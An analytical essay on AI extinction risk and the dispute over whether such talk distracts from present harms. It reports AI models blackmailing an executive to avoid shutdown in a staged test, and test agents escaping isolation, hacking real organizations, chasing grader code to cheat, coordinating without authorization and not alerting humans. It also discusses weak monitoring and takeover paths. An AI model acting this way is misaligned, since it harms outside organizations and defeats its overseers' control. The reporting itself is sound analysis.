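In June 2025 Anthropic published a staged experiment in which AI models handled the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the 96% figure does not measure how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.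 In a version where Claude first wrote down whether the situation seemed real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs it called real and about 7% of those it called a test.

The best-known expert estimates come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey and asked almost the same questions as in 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results. Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction.

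| Event whose probability respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

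The answers are also inconsistent. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the mention of control may have made respondents think of a specific scenario. Either way, few respondents seem to have had a firm estimate.

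Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey and the outlook of its funders, who have ties to effective altruism. Another complaint was that each extinction question went to only some respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a separate question asked everyone to estimate the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and that the median answer was again 5%. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the published answers are older than the agents that caused the incidents.

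The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond the AI safety community. It is much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

### The break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chan stresses in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here's why it matters* that no human hacker was directing them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was testing how well they could find security flaws, and said they were looking for the test's answers.

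Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on 16 July and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was, according to HRD's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. At first Hugging Face didn't know whether they had also reached customer data, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) says that by the end of July OpenAI had found that the agents had affected more outside organizations than it first reported, including customers of other AI infrastructure services.

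OpenAI then brought in investigators from two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their August report described a much larger event, in which about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without authorization and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Slabe (2026) in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

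The investigators also revised OpenAI's account of the motive. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that the agents had already found a way to cheat before they attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved were seeking the source code of the software that would grade them, though their aims varied and were sometimes unclear. Some wrote that people had not approved what they were doing but continued anyway, and no agent alerted a person. Agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers this much more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI has said little about the compromise.

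OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had reached the open internet, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Those six runs are about one in 23,500, and nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents at the time. Claude had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that in one case it uploaded malicious software, which ran on 15 systems before its removal. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that had left the test environments unsealed, but conceded that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior".

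On 5 August Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Expert Urges Governments to Bring Development to "Grinding Halt"*.

More cases came out in September. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked a German wiki. It also describes an incident at RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. The researchers who discovered it said agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their actions "benign". Security researchers also allege attacks on more than two dozen other sites, which OpenAI had not confirmed by mid-September. In October, Anthropic disclosed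 that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

The known damage is mainly exposed data and credentials, and malicious software on other people's systems. This harm is documented, though milder than six months in jail. As with wrongful arrests, the count is a minimum, because companies reported several of the incidents themselves and OpenAI's first account left out most of the agents involved.

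### A warning of takeover

Many AI safety researchers saw the Hugging Face attack as an early form of what they had long predicted. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) connects it to decades of warnings that powerful AI would go wrong in dangerous ways. The attack also resembles the reward hacking described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the investigation, compared what it found with incidents from six months earlier. She wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which agents first take over the company that made them. The figure is her impression of how much of that path is already visible, not a probability of takeover, and the rest of the path could be much harder. Cotra also doubts that people will get another warning this clear, because later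 groups of agents may hide their activity better and companies may play it down.

The agents' cooperation surprised even some pessimists. Kokotajlo had expected them to be more selfish and more willing to report each other, but some gave up their remaining computing resources to collect information for others. This does not fit well with the theory that each agent will try to keep itself running. It also weakens the case for using some AI agents to monitor others.

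In September the warnings reached a much wider public. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Within days, two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, said they were leaving to join METR.

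In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) objects that Coxon was a junior researcher repeating claims that Bostrom had made in 2014, and that journalists assumed the people who build the technology must know best. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, gives Coxon more credit because he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus accepts Coxon's testimony about what people inside the companies believe, but sees little reason to think that they understand how the world works outside their field.

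Marcus seems right that a warning can be sincere without being accurate. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, because giving up a job is a sacrifice, and it counts against the idea that such warnings are only marketing. But it doesn't show that Hubinger's figure is accurate. That figure is an informed personal judgement that isn't based on measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable". His opinion is respected, but it doesn't add any new observations.

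### A collapsed bridge

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, objects to describing AI agents as rogue machines. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it badly, and she wants them to ask the same about AI agents (NeoTeo, *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms*, 2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she describes the products as "faulty, unreliable systems" that their makers market as superintelligent. She argues that the companies are lobbying for self-regulation so that courts can't hold them liable under existing laws. She also told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI*, that talk of extinction carries the coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She further claims that such warnings distract from existing harms. Whether they do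 is a separate question that depends on what the public and lawmakers pay attention to.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She also thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as autonomous, because this makes the models look powerful and the company look less responsible.

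The bridge comparison is weakest for what the agents did after they escaped. Poor isolation explains how they reached the internet, but nobody designed them to break into Hugging Face. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, whereas no one can yet reliably predict what a trained model will do. Gebru's supporters could reply that this makes the companies more culpable, because an engineer who can't calculate a bridge's load shouldn't open it.

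The two readings lead to different predictions. If the main cause is careless engineering, break-ins should happen mostly where isolation is poor and become rare once companies fix it, even as models improve. If the main cause is training that gives agents unintended aims, better isolation will help only for a while. More capable agents would then cause worse incidents, including at careful companies and outside tests.

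The evidence so far is mixed. The Anthropic and Meta cases fit Gebru's reading well, because someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was meant to isolate them, which fits the takeover reading better, unless Khlaaf is right that ordinary precautions would have contained them. Poor isolation alone also does not easily explain why the agents persisted in actions that some of them had described as unapproved. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the companies were deliberately testing hacking skills, so neither side can assume that the same models would do this in everyday use.

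### Limits on development or liability for damage

People who expect a takeover mostly want limits on development. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger calls for regulation and moratoriums to stop AI's computing power and complexity from growing. Coxon is more hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, which he thinks the Hugging Face attack has made easier to reach.

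A reading that bridges the two communities supports making companies liable for the damage their agents do. Gebru thinks existing law would address much of the problem if governments applied it. Slabe wants a new criminal offence for companies whose agents cause preventable harm. Versions of both remedies have since appeared in bills and lawsuits.

A government could adopt both. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, argues that liability would itself slow development, because companies would hold back agents they couldn't control. Biilmann, whose company Netlify hosts websites, says that if its staff attacked a competitor, even by accident, he could hardly blame the computers and would expect serious legal consequences. He thinks the fears of people like Coxon are genuine, but that the world is very unlikely to go from no problems to extinction without serious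 accidents in between, and such accidents would give the courts time to act.

Cotra's warning casts doubt on this assumption. If later agents hide what they do, or companies conceal it, there may be few accidents for a court to examine. Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible damage grows, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it expects to earn $5 billion from the release, the threat of a lawsuit won't stop it.

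In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) argues that liability works when everyone knows whose agents did the damage, as in the Hugging Face case, but fails when the agents have no owner.

Large companies can help write limits on development and then use them against smaller competitors or as a substitute for liability, which Gebru calls "regulatory capture". A pause would also do little for Hugging Face if it exempted companies from paying for past damage.

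The sharper disagreement is over language. Gebru and Khlaaf fear that calling the agents "rogue" excuses the people who built them. But the law can recognize that a dog bit someone and still hold its owner liable. Similarly, a court could accept every detail of the METR and Redwood investigation and still hold OpenAI responsible, and the records of what the agents did might be the best evidence against the company.

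### METR's review of Anthropic

The incidents raised the question of how dangerous current models are in the hands of the companies that build them. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October.

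METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples not included in the public version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

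METR belongs to the AI safety community and employs Cotra, so it is hard to accuse it of playing down catastrophic risks. Its conclusion is compatible with hers, because agents can show many of the behaviours a takeover would need and still lack the skill to carry one out. But the reason the risk is low matters, since safeguards might keep working as models improve, whereas companies are trying to overcome the limits on capability. People who favour limits on development can therefore cite the review even though its conclusion for July 2026 was reassuring. The review also supports the case for liability, because weak monitoring is the kind of fault that a court can judge.

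### From a break-in to extinction

The incidents settle most of the first step in the four-step chain, because AI agents took serious actions that nobody asked for, outside a laboratory and against real organizations. Anyone who thought this was impossible, or would require far more advanced AI, was wrong. People who already expected it have less reason to change their estimate.

The second step happened in part. Nobody stopped the agents before they did damage, and Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed old tests. But Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing where it came from, and investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents had done. Anyone who had assumed companies would notice such behaviour at once should raise their estimate for this step.

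The incidents offer little evidence for the last two steps. No public account shows agents keeping control of important systems despite determined efforts to remove them. Marcus argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would not necessarily kill every human, and that nobody has explained convincingly how it would. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

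This objection is strong against a prediction that everyone will die by 2030, but weaker against existential risk as a whole, which includes a permanent loss of human control that some or most people survive. The survey questions combine extinction and disempowerment for this reason, so their medians don't show how many respondents expected extinction.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure is most relevant to the third step, because agents that controlled the company running them could interfere with attempts to correct them. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published enough for outsiders to judge how close its agents came to having that control.

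## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of distraction

The break-ins of 2026 revived the distraction hypothesis, the old charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from documented harms. The dispute over it became public in March 2023, when a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks published an open letter, and researchers whose paper it cited rejected the letter within days.

### The letter and the reply

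The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also proposed lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm caused by AI.

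More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

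The works the institute cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that argued that language models piece together patterns of words without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it shifts responsibility from the builders of a system to the system itself. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' output.

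Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. This was an overstatement, because the institute had raised propaganda and job losses and asked for liability for harm caused by AI. But it treated these mostly as future dangers. Gebru and colleagues named people already affected, such as workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems and artists whose work companies had taken. The proposed pause would have done little for these people, because GPT-4 and every earlier system would have stayed in use. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

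In October 2023 the institute joined the youth organization Encode Justice in a second letter, which proposed three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

### The extinction statement and *Nature*'s editorial

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)). Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its release, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. The statement did not commit signatories to a particular remedy or mention any documented harms.

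Critics replied the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They said the executives who signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments if they really thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. An executive could answer that the danger is some years away and that rivals would carry on regardless, but would then be conceding that the danger is not immediate.

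In June, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and increases competition between countries to develop AI. They also complained that a small group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

### The argument in three premises

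Critics rarely spell out the whole argument. It needs three premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them that would otherwise go to documented harms.
3. Documented harms deserve that share more, because they are certain, they are happening now, and they fall on people with little power.

If all three are true, people who influence the public debate should talk less about extinction. The distraction hypothesis is only the factual part of this argument, which also depends on a moral judgement about which harms matter most. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think lawmakers should spend their time on extinction.

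### Limits on attention and money

The fullest case for the first premise is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a mid-2023 essay by three academics and a Google vice president. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Public attention also tends to gather around one subject, because people take cues from each other about what deserves notice. Societies already set priorities among threats. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing a strike because they consider other problems more pressing.

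Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Total attention to AI can also grow. Suppose a parliament's committees spend 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on documented harms. If fear of extinction doubles the total and half of it goes to documented harms, their share falls from 80% to 50%, but their hours rise from 80 to 100.

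However, the extra 100 hours must come from time spent on something else. Richards and colleagues worry that concern about extinction could draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as from other AI problems. The limits are also stricter for a legislature than for a newspaper, which can add an article. A legislature with room for only one AI law in a session must choose what to include in it.

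### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews and tested it step by step. In their version, talk of extinction distracts through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They doubted all four:

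- Funding for generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.
- Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down.
- Companies also respond to present harms, especially those that damage their brands. In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature.
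- California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak, though they acknowledge some trade-offs. Their examples show that documented harms continued to receive attention, but those harms might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute. Later studies tested the distraction claim more directly, including the survey experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

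Distraction could also affect the content of laws. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models. Such limits make sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but they could make models harder to inspect for bias and protect large companies from competition. Regulators worried about extinction might therefore pass a law that made documented harms harder to address, even if they had time to consider both.

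Richards and colleagues go further, claiming that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, which implies that time spent on biased software is taken from work on loss of control. Their claim holds only if work on known harms also does most of what is needed to prevent extinction.

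Brauner and Chan (2023), who had both helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing either kind of harm helps with the other because the two have common causes. They describe an American health program meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. The designers had failed to specify what they wanted, and alignment researchers fear the same failure in more powerful systems. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and public control over computing power as remedies for both kinds of harm.

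This is a good answer where the remedies overlap. But an audit for racial bias and a test of whether a model can break out of its environment need different experts and different data, so someone still has to decide how many of each to pay for.

### Which harms deserve priority

The moral premise is the hardest to settle. Price (2024), a philosopher, opposes it in *Big bang, low bar* with a rule from safety engineering: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make a seal fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the actual rate at about 1 in 100.

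Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude safety standard for a technology that threatens everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times higher. Even if the respondents overestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, it would be far above the standard. Price concludes that those who want to set the risk aside have to meet a very high burden of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors did not come close to meeting it.

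Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a loss is treated as infinite, any chance of it, however small, outweighs every other concern. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so his argument doesn't depend on infinite losses.

Price's rule is a strong reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. That also depends on how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average, more than most projects on documented harms could save. If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves eight. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth, whereas a lawyer can say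 how many wrongly accused people a similar grant would help.

Richards and colleagues also think humanity has time to wait, because an AI system would need people until machines ran the whole economy, from mines to power plants, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence at these steps, since it could manipulate people and markets to get what it needed. Brauner and Chan add that even 20 years is a short time to build international institutions. Their argument assumes only that governments are slow, so it applies even if no superintelligence can outwit everyone.

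Some documented harms of AI fall on people with little power and few lobbyists. Brauner and Chan themselves describe how Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. An AI safety researcher can reply that extinction would also kill the poor, and that future generations have no vote. But the rich and powerful have a selfish reason to prevent extinction, since they would die too, and no such reason to fix a welfare system they will never use. Bristow and colleagues record a harsher version of this complaint, that elites focus on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. Public pressure may therefore matter more for documented harms, even for someone who considers extinction the greater evil.

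### What a company's motive can show

Critics often add that companies promote fear of extinction to avoid liability or to shape regulation in their favour. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the US government license companies to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran rival Stability AI, called licences "kinda moat", a barrier that protects established companies from competitors (The Conversation). *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Gebru made her charge of regulatory capture in October 2026, two days after President Trump and executives including Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

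The charge is plausible for some companies and some proposals. Swoboda and colleagues think distraction would be a risky strategy because frightened voters tend to want more regulation, but a company may welcome regulation that it can afford and its competitors can't. The charge fits the 2023 documents less well. The Future of Life Institute asked for liability for harm caused by AI and wrote that unelected technology leaders must not make decisions about its development. According to Brauner and Chan, most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry.

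Even a proven motive would not settle whether the danger is real. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary and may exaggerate the risk, but its motive does not change how many burglaries occur. A motive does affect how much weight to give someone's word. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning provides no evidence, and a listener who thought the risk was 5% should keep that estimate rather than lower it to zero out of distrust. Price therefore recommends ignoring attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the motive bears on the credibility of their advice.

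A company that wants to build more powerful systems without interference also has a reason to call extinction a distraction, so judging the arguments by motive would discredit both sides. Nick Clegg, as Meta's president of global affairs, argued that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of predictions about future AI. A vice president at Google co-wrote the essay on finite attention.

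They are more useful for judging remedies. A lawmaker who suspects that a licensing scheme would protect large companies from competition can check what a licence would cost a small company and whether holding one would shield a large company from lawsuits.

### The founders' philosophy

Some critics see the motive as philosophical rather than financial. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist" organization. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. Gebru and colleagues associated the institute with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonize space and create trillions of digital people, and said that this ideology ignores the harm AI does now.

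Gebru and Torres later developed this criticism by arguing that AI safety is linked to eugenics. They argue that a group of ideologies motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their account, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in the movement to build AGI, whose members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

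In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether a label that covers so many beliefs is informative. Fear of extinction also doesn't require longtermism. Hinton said in 2023 that AI could surpass human abilities within five to 20 years. If that led to extinction, most of the victims would be people already alive, and ordinary concern for them would be reason enough to try to prevent it.

The criticism is more persuasive when applied to priorities, because concern for trillions of future people can outweigh any evidence about a biased welfare program. But many in AI safety could accept Gebru and Torres's final recommendation, which is to build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a machine that can do everything.

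### The argument returns in 2026

The distraction argument returned in September 2026, after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and researchers who had resigned issued warnings. Altman, Amodei and Musk had just called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote in The Intercept that, whatever the three believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

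The resignations and the investigators' report on Hugging Face explain the timing at least as well. The growing opposition is also some evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not prevented it. Lennard could answer that the September warnings reached far more people than earlier ones and had yet to take effect.

In 2023 critics spoke mainly of biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy. Richards and colleagues even called AI's carbon emissions "minuscule" compared with those of the whole computing sector. By 2026 data centres were among the leading examples of harm. In November Gebru told Duran that the centres' environmental toll was devastating and that they weren't really necessary.

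The other new theme was war. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons program, and military aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before officials discovered the error. Marcetic also partly blames Maven, a targeting tool from the company Palantir, for an American attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly cut the time spent choosing targets from hours to a few minutes and assumed that Maven would catch mistakes. In both cases people made the decisions, based on bad advice from software, although Lennard and others write of AI war machines.

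These examples strengthen the argument because the deaths of schoolchildren are a far graver documented harm than a rejected job application, but they also blur its main contrast between documented and anticipated harms. Nobody was hurt over the Chinese ship, and the case matters because it might have led to war, which is an anticipated harm. The remedies also overlap more than before. Brauner and Chan had already called in 2023 for avoiding lethal autonomous weapons, and a limit on data centres would slow the training of more powerful models, whatever the reason for imposing it.

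The argument also gained supporters who think highly of AI. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026) that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but he feared they would be unable to talk about anything else. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and more discussion of benefits such as tutoring. Mollick calls AI "a superhuman researcher", whereas Gebru calls the products faulty and unreliable. Both think extinction gets too much attention, but they disagree about what should get more. Mollick's claim is also an impression from public debate, and he doesn't measure how much the discussion of extinction has displaced other topics.

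Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. That argument doesn't affect the records of what the agents did.

The main reply is based on those records. In The Nation, Futrelle compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since a person who sees one in an apartment should assume there are more. He concluded that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. His comparison is a good reason to expect more break-ins but a much weaker reason to expect extinction.

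*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) addresses the political left, where many dismiss warnings about AI as "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips concedes that Silicon Valley has oversold many things before and that earlier predictions of doom, such as runaway nanotechnology, came to nothing. But earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false, and suspicion of hype can't replace examining the evidence. Phillips also notes that some of those raising alarms have no stake in AI companies, among them Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey's warning, which was about banks' infrastructure, is good evidence that serious concern about AI extends beyond the industry, but not that the concern is about extinction.

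## Experiments and data on whether talk of extinction distracts

In 2023 both sides of the distraction argument relied mostly on examples, such as a statement that left out documented harms or an executive order that covered them. In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim by studying whether reading about extinction makes members of the public less concerned about the harm AI does now.

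### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

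Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep their tone and politics consistent across groups.

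Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be. In Study 2, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

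Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies before collecting the data. Registration stops researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results, but if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report adjusted P values. A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and the adjustment raises it to allow for the number of tests.

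The extinction headlines shifted people's views about extinction. They raised the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, and both effects remained significant after adjustment. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31 and not significant (adjusted P = 0.25). If people had ignored the headlines, a lack of distraction would be little evidence that talk of extinction does not distract.

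The next table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate risks. A negative number is a sign of distraction. The approximate 95% intervals are derived from the published effects and unadjusted P values. For the two P values that round to zero, the table gives the widest interval consistent with the rounding.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Effect in points | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P value |
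|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
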